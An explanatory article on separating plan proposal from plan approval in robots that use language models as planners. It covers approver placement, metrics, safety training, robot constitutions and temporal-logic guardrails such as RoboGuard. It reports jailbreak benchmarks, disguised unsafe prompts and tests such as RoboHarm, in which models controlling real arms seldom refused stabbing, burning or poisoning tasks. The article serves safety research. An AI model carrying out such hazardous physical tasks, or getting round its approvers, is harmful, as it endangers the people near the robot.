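# Separating plan proposal from plan approval in robots driven by language models

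## How a language-model robot plans, and where a plan can be checked

A language-model robot takes instructions in ordinary language and uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, as its planner, which works out which of the robot's skills to use and in what order. A planner can propose a step that is dangerous or intrusive, or one that the person giving the order had no right to request. One remedy is to have a separate component, the approver, examine the instruction, the plan or the next action and decide whether the robot may act. Developers also call this component a filter, gate or guardrail. Researchers disagree about what the approver should be. Some build it from formal rules, some use a second model, and some pass the hard cases to a person. Others would rather train a planner that doesn't need an approver.

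### From a sentence to a movement

A planner chooses among skills, which are ready-made routines such as "go to", "open" or "pick up", and lower-level software turns each skill into movement. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated household tasks for testing safety, uses a simple version of this arrangement. Its planner receives the instruction, a list of 17 skills, the types of object in the scene, a picture from the robot's viewpoint and the properties of visible objects. It then writes a list of steps, such as "find vase" and "break vase" for an instruction to break a vase. For each step, a controller checks conditions such as whether the object is within reach, then translates the step into simulator commands.

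Newer systems put a learned model at the lower level too. In Google DeepMind's version, described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), a reasoning model observes the room, works out the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model (a network that converts camera images and a verbal command into motor control) moves the robot. Developers declare the action model, or a navigation program, as a tool, which the planner invokes through an ordinary software call. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) shows a four-legged Spot robot fetching a snack this way. Humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines also use one model to follow the workflow and another to control arms and hands, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Each call is a convenient place for a check, because at that moment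 the next movement exists only as a short piece of text.

To fill in such a call, the planner has to connect the words of the instruction with things in the house, using a world model, the robot's stored description of the rooms, objects and people around it. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. Some planners weigh how useful each skill would be for the instruction against how likely it is to work in the current state of the room. Others write the scene out as a formal problem, with a list of objects and starting conditions. Both methods simplify the scene, so a jar behind a row of other jars may count as "reachable". Some facts are also missing from the description. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass or friction uncertain.

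Suppose someone tells a household robot to "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom". A reasonable plan has six steps: go to the kitchen, open the fridge, pick up the bottle, close the fridge, go to the bedroom, and hand over the bottle. The robot may be able to perform all six, but the planner has no information about what the bottle contains, what condition the person is in, or whether the speaker is allowed to send a robot into that room. The bottle could hold water or somebody else's medicine, and the person could be thirsty, asleep, or a young child.

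### Why limits on motion are not enough

Conventional robot safety deals with motion. Engineers set limits on force, power, speed and distance from people, detect collisions, and plan paths that avoid them. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that these methods handle only hazards that someone can specify in advance as limits on the robot's state. A robot can carry a bottle of drain cleaner to a toddler's bedside at a safe speed, with a gentle grip, and without hitting anything. On a physical arm, Zhu and colleagues watched Claude Opus 5.5 drop a phone into a bowl of water and GPT-6 Astra carry a cup of milk over a power strip, both without a collision.

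This leaves out semantic safety, which depends on what objects and actions mean together. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full, such as keeping a soft toy off a hot stove or not serving peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. Small changes in the scene can alter how risky an action is. In *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026), a robot carries a cup of water directly above a laptop, which is collision-free but risky. A shelf between the cup and the laptop would remove much of the risk.

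A motion-level safeguard can enforce this kind of constraint once it is supplied. The filter in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) converted rules such as "no water above the laptop" into mathematical limits on the arm's motion and applied them in a real kitchen. The main difficulty is therefore knowing which constraint applies. In the bottle example, even knowing the right motion constraint would not be enough, because no path to the bedroom is safe if the bottle's contents are wrong for the person there.

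Social safety means freedom from harms that involve no injury or breakage, such as invasion of privacy, discrimination, intimidation, or a robot obeying someone who has no right to give the order. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) examined language models for direct discrimination in robot tasks, including how close to come to a person, which facial expression to show, and how to help in a rescue or at home. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that checks instructions before planning, and includes fear, intimidation, and loss of privacy or dignity among the hazards. A robot that enters a bedroom uninvited may cause this kind of harm even if the bottle holds water.

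A robot still needs the older safeguards, such as motion limits, even when an approver checks its plans. It can crush someone's hand while carrying out a sensible plan, and Kim and colleagues stress that a valid plan does not guarantee safe motion, contact or force.

### Three points at which to check the errand

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing approvers by when they intervene. An instruction check takes place before planning begins, a plan check examines the finished plan, and an action check examines each low-level action just before it runs.

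An instruction check can use the speaker's words and, in some designs, a camera view or a profile of the person whom the robot serves. Sometimes the words alone reveal the hazard. For example, *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) used instructions for a robot arm to move a harmful object to a place such as the kids' bowl or the cat's platter. The instruction in the bottle errand names no such hazard. An approver could notice that it does not specify the bottle's contents and that a bedroom is private, but could not tell which bottle the planner will choose or whether the plan includes a knock at the door, because there is no plan yet. Cameras don't help much if they show a closed fridge. The advantage of checking this early is that a rejection wastes little work, since the planner has not run and the robot has not moved.

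A plan check lets the approver examine the order of events and notice, for example, that the fridge stays open or that the robot enters the bedroom without knocking. The approver can also compare the plan with written rules, as RoboGuard does in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. It can catch an ambiguity if the world model lists two bottles and the planner picks one without flagging the choice. But the plan depends on the accuracy of the world model. If nobody has recorded what the bottle contains, the plan will identify it only by a label, and the entry recording an awake adult in the bedroom may be hours old. A plan check also requires a complete plan. The planner in Zhu and colleagues' system proposes one action or skill at a time, so there is no full plan to inspect, and their design has no check at this point.

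An action check has the most recent evidence. When the robot is about to grasp the bottle, its camera may have the label in view, and at the bedroom door it may show that the person is asleep. By then, though, the fridge is open or the robot is in the corridor holding a bottle, so if the check blocks the next action, somebody has to deal with the unfinished task. A single action can also look harmless in isolation. The approver needs the history to connect picking up a bottle of medicine with giving it to the wrong patient. Zhu and colleagues give their action check the original instruction and the last five executed actions, but only their instruction check receives the earlier rounds of the session. If the speaker mentioned in an earlier round that the person must not drink before surgery, the check at the bedside won't have that fact unless the new instruction repeats it.

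A check made before a long skill starts may be out of date by the time the gripper opens. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a "commit gate", which pauses a running skill just before the gripper opens or the robot pours. The gate covers only those two operations.

Even combined, these checks would leave the errand unresolved in some houses, because a camera cannot show who has permission to enter a room or what is in an unmarked bottle. A person has to provide that information.

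### What the approver can decide

The approver can respond in four ways. It can let the instruction, plan or action run, or block it and end the task. It can also return a plan to the planner, usually with the reason, so that the planner proposes another (replanning), or ask a person a question and decide again after the answer arrives (clarification, which some authors call deferral). For example, the approver should return a plan that omits the knock, but ask a person about an unmarked bottle. Designs differ in which responses they permit at which point. In Zhu and colleagues' system, a rejected instruction ends the task, but a rejected action goes back to the planner. They reason that the planner is the more capable model and should decide whether to give up.

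Control engineers separated proposal from approval long before language models. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, an advanced but unverified controller runs the machine. A certified decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to a simpler certified controller when danger is imminent. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that this prevents bugs in the advanced controller from endangering the machine. Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance, and it has mostly guarded against physical dangers such as collisions, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin applied the idea to ethics with the "ethical governor" for military robots, a component that permits a proposed lethal action only if it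 satisfies constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

### Measuring an approver

Safety alone is easy to achieve. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) points out that a decision module can reject every new command. A robot that never fetches anything will never bring the wrong bottle, but it will also leave a sick person without water. Any useful assessment therefore counts refusals as well as harms.

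| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-hazard rate | unsafe instructions or plans that the approver lets through | all unsafe instructions or plans |
| Harm rate | runs that end in harm | all runs, or all unsafe ones, depending on the study |
| False-positive rate | safe, clear tasks that the robot declines or the approver blocks (unnecessary refusals) | all safe tasks |
| Task completion | safe tasks that the robot finishes | all safe tasks |
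| Latency ratio | average time per task with the approver | average time without it |

A missed hazard does not always lead to harm, because a robot that receives a dangerous instruction may fail to carry it out. Wang and colleagues therefore report how often the dangerous outcome occurs separately from the missed-hazard rate, which they call the bypass rate. Judged by harm alone, a poor approver can look better than it is when paired with a clumsy robot. Clumsiness also affects task completion, so the fair comparison is with the same robot and no approver. Latency figures can mislead too, because a blocked task ends early and an approver that blocks many tasks may seem to add little time.

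Zhu and colleagues calculate their figures differently. Their harm rate is the share of all runs that involve actual or potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Their safe success rate, also over all runs, counts a timely refusal of a dangerous task as a success, so a rate of 80% does not mean that the robot finished 80% of its harmless errands. None of these measures handles a robot's questions well. Asking about the bottle errand is not a false positive, because the task is unclear, but a robot that asked about every glass of water would annoy its users and could still score well.

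Several of the comparisons between approvers use SafeAgentBench, which runs in AI2-THOR, an interactive 3D simulator of household rooms. Of its 750 tasks, 450 are hazardous and 300 are safe ones for comparison. The hazards fall into ten types, five of harm to people and five of harm to property. Most of the hazardous tasks are short and explicit, but 100 come in versions that range from vague to concrete, and in 50 the danger depends on timing, as when the robot must turn off a stove burner within two steps of lighting it. Yin and colleagues do not tell the planner what is inside closed containers, just as a robot could not see into a closed fridge.

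The simulator, AI2-THOR, cannot represent some results of a plan. It has no "wet" state, for example, so it cannot properly register poured water. Yin and colleagues use a language model to judge such plans. The ten hazard types do not include privacy or whether someone has the right to give an order. Other tests have similar limits. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks for robots and other embodied agents remain concentrated in household simulators.

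Results from a simulator may not carry over to a real room. Zhu and colleagues ran 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a physical arm. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks that involved people. On the physical arm, neither model safely moved a cleaver around a person's hand or handed over a small knife, and many attempts ended before the required movement. This is weak evidence, with only one run per task and configuration, but it gives some reason to suspect that a false-positive rate measured in a simulator will underestimate the rate in a house with people in it.

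## Building safety into the planner itself

An approver matters only when the planner proposes something unsafe, so some researchers try to make the planner itself safer. They hope to do without the approver, or at least to give it fewer unsafe plans to reject.

The main argument for building safety into the planner is that the planner has the goal, the scene and the reasons for each step, while a separate approver often has less information. An approver can also only reject a bad step, and the planner still has to find another way to do the job. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to put down a knife because a child is nearby. The instruction is harmless, and a robot that refused it would be left holding the knife. Putting the knife on the table completes the task but leaves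 it within the child's reach. Putting it in a drawer takes a few extra actions but is safe, and if the planner chooses the drawer at the start, no approver has to veto the plan.

A second argument is that outside checks slow the robot down. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) timed two ways of adding a check to each action. Asking the planner's own model to review the action took about 4.7 seconds per call. Simulating two candidate actions and keeping the safer one took 24 to 30 seconds per decision, or 10 to 12 minutes per task. The delay continues for as long as the robot is in use, because an outside check does not change the planner. Separate filters also block some safe tasks.

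### Better planners are not automatically safer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether safety comes with general ability, in which case developers could simply wait for better models. Their benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 planning tasks, each a formal description of objects, facts about the surroundings, and actions with their conditions and effects. A second version of each task, hidden from the planner, attaches dangers to some of the actions. In one task, placing a knife on a table adds one to a danger counter if a child is near the table. The planner can read that a child is near the table, but it doesn't see the danger rule.

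A program then runs the plan through both versions. A plan is feasible if each action is possible when its turn comes and the last one reaches the goal. It is safe if it is feasible and the counter is still zero. Because the program judges the result, not a language model, the same plan always gets the same verdict. A language model wrote the tasks from household planning benchmarks, a database of social norms and US hospital injury records. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that passed the automatic checks.

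Zhang and colleagues report three rates for each model:

- Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks with a working plan.
- Safety (S) is the share with a plan that works and triggers no danger.
- Safety intention (SI) is the share of plans that avoid danger, whether or not they work. To measure it, the program changes the state before each action so that the action can run, then reads the counter at the end.

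Across 23 models and 1,044 of the harder tasks, the share of tasks completed safely (S) was very close to feasibility (F) times safety intention (SI), as one would expect if making a working plan and avoiding danger were roughly independent abilities. A model that manages each half the time will complete about a quarter of its tasks safely. Llama-3.1-405B is close to this example, with a feasibility of 52.5% and a safety intention of 52.0%.

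The two abilities also improve at different rates as models get larger. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility but only 4.5 in safety intention. Bigger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan on 0.4% of tasks, yet its plans were dangerous on 28.7%. The safest model, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, still triggered a danger in nearly one in five of its working plans. Zhang and colleagues accessed the proprietary models in November 2025, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4 came out, so the separation between the two abilities is a more useful result than the individual scores, which no longer describe the best planners.

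Three proprietary reasoning models scored 71% to 81% on safety intention, against 38% to 57% for the open models, so it seems possible to train planners for safety intention. The proprietary models' developers have published too little to show how. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap, since DeepSeek's thinking mode raised feasibility by 47.8 points but safety intention by only about 10.

The dangers that models most often failed to avoid were disproportionately social, such as breaches of privacy or custom. Tasks with social dangers made up 15.7% of the tasks where danger was easiest to avoid and 42.5% of those where it was hardest, even though they needed shorter plans. For example, the planner may be told that a church service is under way and still send the delivery robot in.

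### Rules in the prompt

DESPITE tests planners without telling them what to avoid. The easiest remedy is to give them a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. Developers put it in the planner's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. The planner receives the rules along with the instruction and the camera image, and is supposed to make plans that follow them. This requires no retraining, and anyone can read the rules or change them.

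Sermanet and colleagues studied where such rules should come from. They built the ASIMOV benchmark, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based on real scenes and hospital injury reports, and had a model generate constitutions from real-world data. With the best generated constitution, models reached an alignment rate of 84.3%, roughly how often their judgement of a situation matched the desired one. This was higher than with no constitution or with rules written by people. The models still misjudged about one situation in six, and noticing a danger halfway through its own plan is harder for a model than recognising an undesirable instruction. *Generating Robot Constitutions*, the project's web page (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), describes its example constitutions as research material not intended for deployment.

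Google DeepMind, where this work began, now builds some of the approver's checks into its planner. Hansen and Xu call Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner released in July 2026, the company's safest model, and report that it halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. Parada describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planner refuses to make unsafe calls to the model that moves the robot, recognises impossible tasks, and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

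The company followed this in November with Gemini Robotics 2.5 and ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open set of prompts that disguise unsafe requests. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of these prompts, compared with 82% for ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, relaying Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%. Both accounts describe a large improvement in under four months. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also reviews the robot's reasoning while the robot acts. Infobae reports that safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby.

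Even so, Google DeepMind doesn't rely on the planner alone. Its page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier. The same page says of an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, that its ability to stop for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, which would presumably cover taking a bottle of medicine to a patient.

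General-purpose models are a weaker foundation without such measures. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a test in which three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, controlled real robot arms. The models gave 22 explicit refusals across 300 trials of five deliberately hazardous tasks, and 20 of those came from one model refusing one task.

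### Training on verified plans

Unlike a constitution, *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights, by training it on verified plans. The training problems are based on four standard planning problems: stacking blocks, loading a ferry, carrying objects with two grippers, and tightening nuts with shared spanners. Each has added safety constraints written in a formal language, such as a rule that no block may ever sit on top of a fragile one. A conventional planning program solves the constrained problems, a second program verifies the solutions, and only verified plans go into the training set.

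In training, the planner first learns to imitate the verified plans. It then writes several candidate plans for each problem, and a scoring program derived from formal verification rewards those that approach the goal without breaking a constraint. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, makes plans that score above the group's average more likely. The problems become harder as training continues. The resulting models outperformed much larger proprietary ones on these tasks, including when the problems were written in natural language.

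The prompt in this setup includes the constraints, so the planner learns to obey rules that somebody has written down. That is useful in a warehouse with a fixed list of rules, but less so in a kitchen, where often nobody has thought to mention a hazard such as the metal fork. Fan and colleagues don't claim that training guarantees safety. For a guarantee, they pair the model with SafePilot, an outside assurance framework, and training then makes planning more efficient.

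### Training on the step that went wrong

SafeBranch deals with hazards that the robot creates as it works, such as a tap left running. A whole run may contain only one or two steps that decide whether it is safe, and Lee and colleagues try to teach the planner about exactly those steps. They collect the training data as follows:

1. The untrained planner attempts household tasks in a simulator. Safety conditions that come with the benchmark detect violations, either just before an action or at the end of the task.
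2. A second model, GPT-4o, works out which step was responsible and writes a short correction. When the planner is about to wipe a running fan with a wet towel, for example, the correction is to switch the fan off first.
3. The simulator returns to that step, and the planner proposes a new action with the correction in view.
4. The researchers delete the correction. This leaves a "branch pair", one unsafe and one safe action for the same situation and the same history.

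After filtering, 475 pairs from the training tasks remained. The planner first imitates the safe actions for a short time, then trains on the pairs with this loss:

L = −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)), where r = log π(y | h) − log π_ref(y | h)

Here h is the situation, y is an action, π is the planner in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. The plus sign marks the safe action and the minus sign the unsafe one. σ is the logistic function, and β sets the strength of the training signal. The loss falls as the safe action becomes more probable, relative to the unsafe one, than it was under the frozen copy.

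The pairing matters a lot. When Lee and colleagues applied the same kind of loss to whole safe and unsafe runs, the planner completed none of the 32 evaluation tasks safely, presumably because two whole runs differ in many ways unrelated to safety. Deleting the correction also matters, because a planner trained with the corrections left in came to depend on them, and in one case justified an action by citing guidance no longer in its input.

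### The trained planner against separate checks

Lee and colleagues compared their planner with three checks on the same untrained model, Qwen3-VL-32B. In self-verification, the model reviews each action it proposes and tries again if it flags a hazard. Lookahead simulates two candidate actions and picks the one with the better safety score. The third check uses GPT-4o as an outside critic. The main test was the 32 held-out tasks from IS-Bench, a household benchmark. One variant added an object to each scene, and another replaced the object that the task was about. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed safely.

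| Planner | IS-Bench (32 tasks) | Object added (147) | Target replaced (138) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.6 / 3.1 | 89.9 / 5.1 | 80.3 / 4.8 |
| Untrained, self-verification | 60.7 / 7.1 | 69.3 / 5.3 | 65.1 / 8.2 |
| Untrained, lookahead | 21.9 / 0.0 | 24.4 / 6.1 | 13.3 / 4.4 |
| Trained by imitation only | 59.4 / 21.9 | 71.4 / 34.7 | 75.5 / 43.4 |
| SafeBranch | 59.4 / 28.1 | 81.9 / 35.5 | 69.4 / 46.9 |
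| Untrained, GPT-4o critic | 65.6 / 40.6 | 76.2 / 52.4 | 72.3 / 61.6 |

Training clearly beats self-verification, which barely helps, perhaps because a model that misses a hazard while planning misses it again while checking. The self-verifier was also a weak approver, because when its retries ran out, the robot carried out the last proposal even if the check had flagged it. Imitating the safe actions accounts for much of SafeBranch's gain, and the two methods differ by only two of the 32 main tasks.

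The outside critic did better than the trained planner at safe completion in all three tests. On the main test, the untrained planner with the critic had 13 safe completions out of 32, against 9 for SafeBranch. It also met more of the individual safety conditions, 68.0% against 46.7%, though the two were level on that measure when the target object changed. This is some evidence against the view that a planner can do without a separate approver. But the critic probably had an unfair advantage, because its checks appear to have been triggered by the benchmark's own safety conditions, which an approver in a real house would not have.

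In Lee and colleagues' logs for the scenes with an added object, all 56 warnings that the critic's check raised before an action were correct. This doesn't support their suggestion that the critic flags too much in unfamiliar scenes and so aborts tasks. In 34 of the 46 runs in these scenes that failed on safety, the critic identified the missing clean-up step, but the planner's new plan left it out again. That is a good reason to train the planner even if an approver stays in place.

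Over many tasks, training the planner to be safe takes less compute than having a critic check every step. SafeBranch used 67.1 GPU-hours and 1,875 calls to GPT-4o, all before deployment. A critic that checks every step would make that many calls in about 235 tasks.

The larger concern is that the planner has so far learned mostly the hazards it has examples of. On SafetyALFRED, a second household benchmark, training raised accuracy on hazards from 27.4% to 43.8%, compared with 32.3% for self-verification. Accuracy rose from 3.4% to 42.8% on property damage but stayed at 7.9% on food spoilage, for which the method had produced no training pairs. Across the IS-Bench tests, the trained planner met 92 of 149 conditions on chemical hazards but only 8 of 36 on fire. The evidence for even this limited learning comes from one training run, tested only in simulators.

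### Refusals that depend on the scene

The main objection to relying on the planner is that nobody knows exactly what triggers its refusals. It may decline a dangerous task because of the danger, or because the scene resembles others in which it learned to decline. *Refusals That Bend* (Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a single ordinary object to the scene turned about a fifth of a constitution-guided planner's refusals into unsafe plans. Objects come and go in a house all day, so a refusal that depends on them isn't much protection. A fixed rule about the hazard would give the same result each time, if someone had written it and the robot's world model still recorded the hazard.

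DESPITE shows a milder version of the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant actions to the task descriptions, safety intention fell by an average of 10.9 points across seven models. GPT-5-mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its safety rate dropped by 22.9 points.

Supporters of the planner-only approach can reply that Lin and colleagues tested rules in a prompt, which is the shallowest way to build safety in. Both sides of a branch pair share the same scene, so its clutter can't explain why one action is better than the other. The test with an added object gives this argument some support: SafeBranch completed 35.5% of those tasks safely, against 5.1% for the untrained planner. But the variants were built on IS-Bench's own tasks, so the planner may have seen some of the underlying hazards in training. The test also measured safe completion, so a planner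 could do well on it and still abandon a refusal when the scene changes.

Lin and colleagues want better training that bases refusals on what would happen if the robot acted, rather than on how visible the hazard is. DESPITE could supply some of the training data, because each task comes with a safe plan, an unsafe plan and a record of which action causes harm under which conditions. A planner trained this way would still need testing in real rooms, where a spill can't be undone.

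## Checking plans against formal rules

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that robots need safety components outside the planner. Training improves a planner's usual behaviour, but it puts no barrier between a bad decision and the motors. Even if a trained planner rarely proposed anything dangerous, its deployers would still need to find out when it fails, and they could fix a failure only by retraining the model that does all the robot's other planning. The paper proposes sending every plan through a "decision gate" that the planner cannot bypass, and every motor command through an "action gate" that enforces physical limits. Engineers could inspect and test each gate separately, and replace it when requirements change.

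This design argument relies on worked scenarios, without measurements. It makes a good case that a planner alone can't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that a separate gate would catch enough of the planner's mistakes to justify blocking some safe tasks. It also leaves open what to build the gate from, and formal logic is one candidate.

### Why use logic

A person might tell a robot, "Don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge." To enforce this, an approver has to decide whether a particular sequence of actions complies. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the most common temporal logic in this work, makes that question exact. It starts from statements that are true or false at each step, such as grabbed(pie), and combines them with ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "implies") and with operators for time:

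- G p: p is true at every step.
- F p: p is true at some step, now or later.
- X p: p is true at the next step.
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true.
- p W q: the same, except that q may never become true, in which case p stays true throughout.

The pie rule becomes ¬grabbed(pie) W in(fish, fridge).

Standard software converts such a formula into an automaton, a set of states with arrows between them. Each step of a plan moves the automaton along one arrow to a state that records whether the plan has kept the rule so far. Like DESPITE's scoring program, the automaton always gives the same result for the same plan, whatever justification the planner attaches.

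### The Safety Chip

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built an early approver of this kind for language-model robots, and later systems define themselves against it. It works as follows:

1. A person writes the rules in English, one short sentence at a time.
2. A language model swaps the names of things for placeholders, translates each sentence into a formula and puts the names back.
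3. An expert in the logic checks the formulas.
4. Software joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton.
5. The planner proposes one action at a time, and a monitor works out which facts the action would change. If the automaton would reach a state from which no continuation could satisfy the rules, the monitor removes the action.
6. A language model explains the violation in a sentence or two, and the planner tries again with the explanation in its prompt.

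In one demonstration, a robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf while following ten rules. The monitor blocked the robot from going to the bedside table because it had not yet been to the bookshelf, and later from picking up the book because the coffee machine was off. When the planner tried to stop after shelving the book, the monitor blocked that too, because another rule required the robot to then put the mail on the office table. A list of forbidden actions could not have expressed this last rule, because it requires the robot to do something later.

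Yang and colleagues compared this with simply putting the rules in the planner's prompt. They used 20 simulated household tasks and up to five rules per task, with GPT-4 as the planner. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot visited rooms, and the other also covered objects. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that broke no rule, then the percentage that completed the task.

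| Planner | Rules about rooms | Rules about rooms and objects |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 38 / 90 | 30 / 94 |
| Rules in the prompt | 56 / 100 | 56 / 100 |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 84 / 76 | 94 / 88 |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 100 / 98 | 100 / 98 |

The experiment's design nearly guaranteed the 100% in the last row. Yang and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if it entered a state that the automaton ruled out, and the monitor used the same automaton to block those states. The simulator also supplied the true location and condition of every object. The second row is more informative because it shows how often a planner breaks rules that are in its prompt. It broke them more often as the number of rules grew. On a physical Spot robot, in two tasks with up to ten rules each, the planner with rules in its prompt never followed all of them when there were more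 than five.

The third row roughly shows how much bad translations matter. Without an expert, up to 16% of runs violated what the rules' writers meant, and the robot finished fewer tasks because some of the mistranslated rules hindered it. The mistakes can be subtle. Yang and colleagues illustrate the pie rule with U where the formula above uses W. Under U the robot must also put the fish in the fridge at some point, which the English sentence doesn't require, so a robot that fetched a book and left the fish alone would break the rule. In a longer example they translate a sentence of the same form with W.

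*SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, uses voting to reduce errors in translating instructions into logical formulas. The system samples 200 translations of an instruction, groups the logically equivalent ones and picks the largest group. This helps unless the model makes the same mistake most of the time. The system also checks each action against the formula while generating the plan. If the next action would break the formula, the software sets that action's probability to zero and the planner samples another.

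### RoboGuard: general rules, applied by a model

Both systems enforce rules that a person has already written about particular rooms and objects. A household robot would need a new set for every house, and probably another whenever the family rearranged the kitchen. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which is designed to withstand deliberate attacks and uses a language model to write the specific rules.

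The designer supplies a description of the robot's commands and three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, a language model receives these along with the current world model, a graph whose nodes are objects and the regions the robot can drive to. The graph's links show which regions connect and from which region the robot can reach each object. For each rule in turn, the language model reasons step by step about how it applies to the scene and writes one or more formulas. Software joins all the formulas into a single safety formula, φ_safe.

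Ravichandran and colleagues call the language model that writes the rules the "root of trust" and never show it the user's instruction. Someone who gets the planner to produce a dangerous plan therefore can't use the same instruction to manipulate the model that writes the rules.

Each basic statement in the formulas pairs a robot command with a place or object, such as goto(region_1) or inspect(knife_1). The planner writes its plans in the same commands, so software can run a plan through the automaton for φ_safe without interpreting ordinary language. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan satisfies the formula, and RoboGuard returns the plan unchanged.

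If it ends anywhere else, RoboGuard returns φ_safe itself. The robot then has a constraint but no plan, and it may do anything that satisfies the constraint, which often includes standing still. Ravichandran and colleagues say the output follows the original plan as closely as safety allows, but their published algorithm, a simplified version of an earlier method, keeps either the whole plan or none of it.

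### A two-room example

Take a robot in a hallway with two rooms to visit, a kitchen and a bedroom, and one command, goto. There are two basic statements, goto(kitchen) and goto(bedroom). The world model shows a person in the bedroom. From the rule against harming anyone, the language model reasons that the robot might collide with this person, and writes:

φ_safe = G ¬goto(bedroom)

RoboGuard's published examples include formulas of just this form, with the same reasoning.

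The automaton needs two states. It starts in "kept", which is accepting. The command goto(kitchen) leaves it there, and goto(bedroom) moves it to "broken", a non-accepting state that it cannot leave.

| Plan | States of the automaton | What RoboGuard returns |
|---|---|---|
| goto(kitchen) | kept, kept | the plan |
| goto(kitchen), goto(bedroom), goto(kitchen) | kept, kept, broken, broken | G ¬goto(bedroom) |

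In the second plan, going back to the kitchen at the end doesn't help, because the robot has already been in the bedroom. The two harmless trips to the kitchen are removed along with the trip to the bedroom.

Like any plan check, this one depends on what the world model contains at the time. If the person leaves and the robot updates its map, nothing in the map prompts the language model to write the formula, and the second plan passes. It also passes if the person is in the bedroom but the robot has not detected them yet. A similar case arose in a test where a physical robot was told to find a person and drive into them. The world model was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a formula that kept it away from them.

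### What the theorem covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that, for any plan p the planner proposes, the component that compares plans with the formula will provide a control plan that is safe "as determined by the safety specifications" φ_safe. The proof treats both the plan and the formula as statements about finite sequences of commands and relies on the guarantees of the earlier method.

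This is a strong result against a bad planner because it holds for every possible p, including plans that an attacker has designed. But it concerns safety relative to φ_safe, which a language model wrote. In the two-room example, if the world model is out of date and the person is in the kitchen, RoboGuard approves a trip to the kitchen and the theorem still holds. It would hold even if the language model wrote no rules, since every plan satisfies an empty list. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on whether the inferred formula matches what the designer means by safety.

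A second gap is that a rule about one command may not cover other commands that cause the same movement. The robot's inspect command also drives it to the region where the object is, so a formula that bars only goto(bedroom) would allow inspect(lamp) when the lamp is in the bedroom, unless the language model also barred that command. The Safety Chip avoids this problem because its statements describe the state of the world, such as which room the robot is in. But it needs reliable information about that state at every step, which Yang and colleagues took from a simulator.

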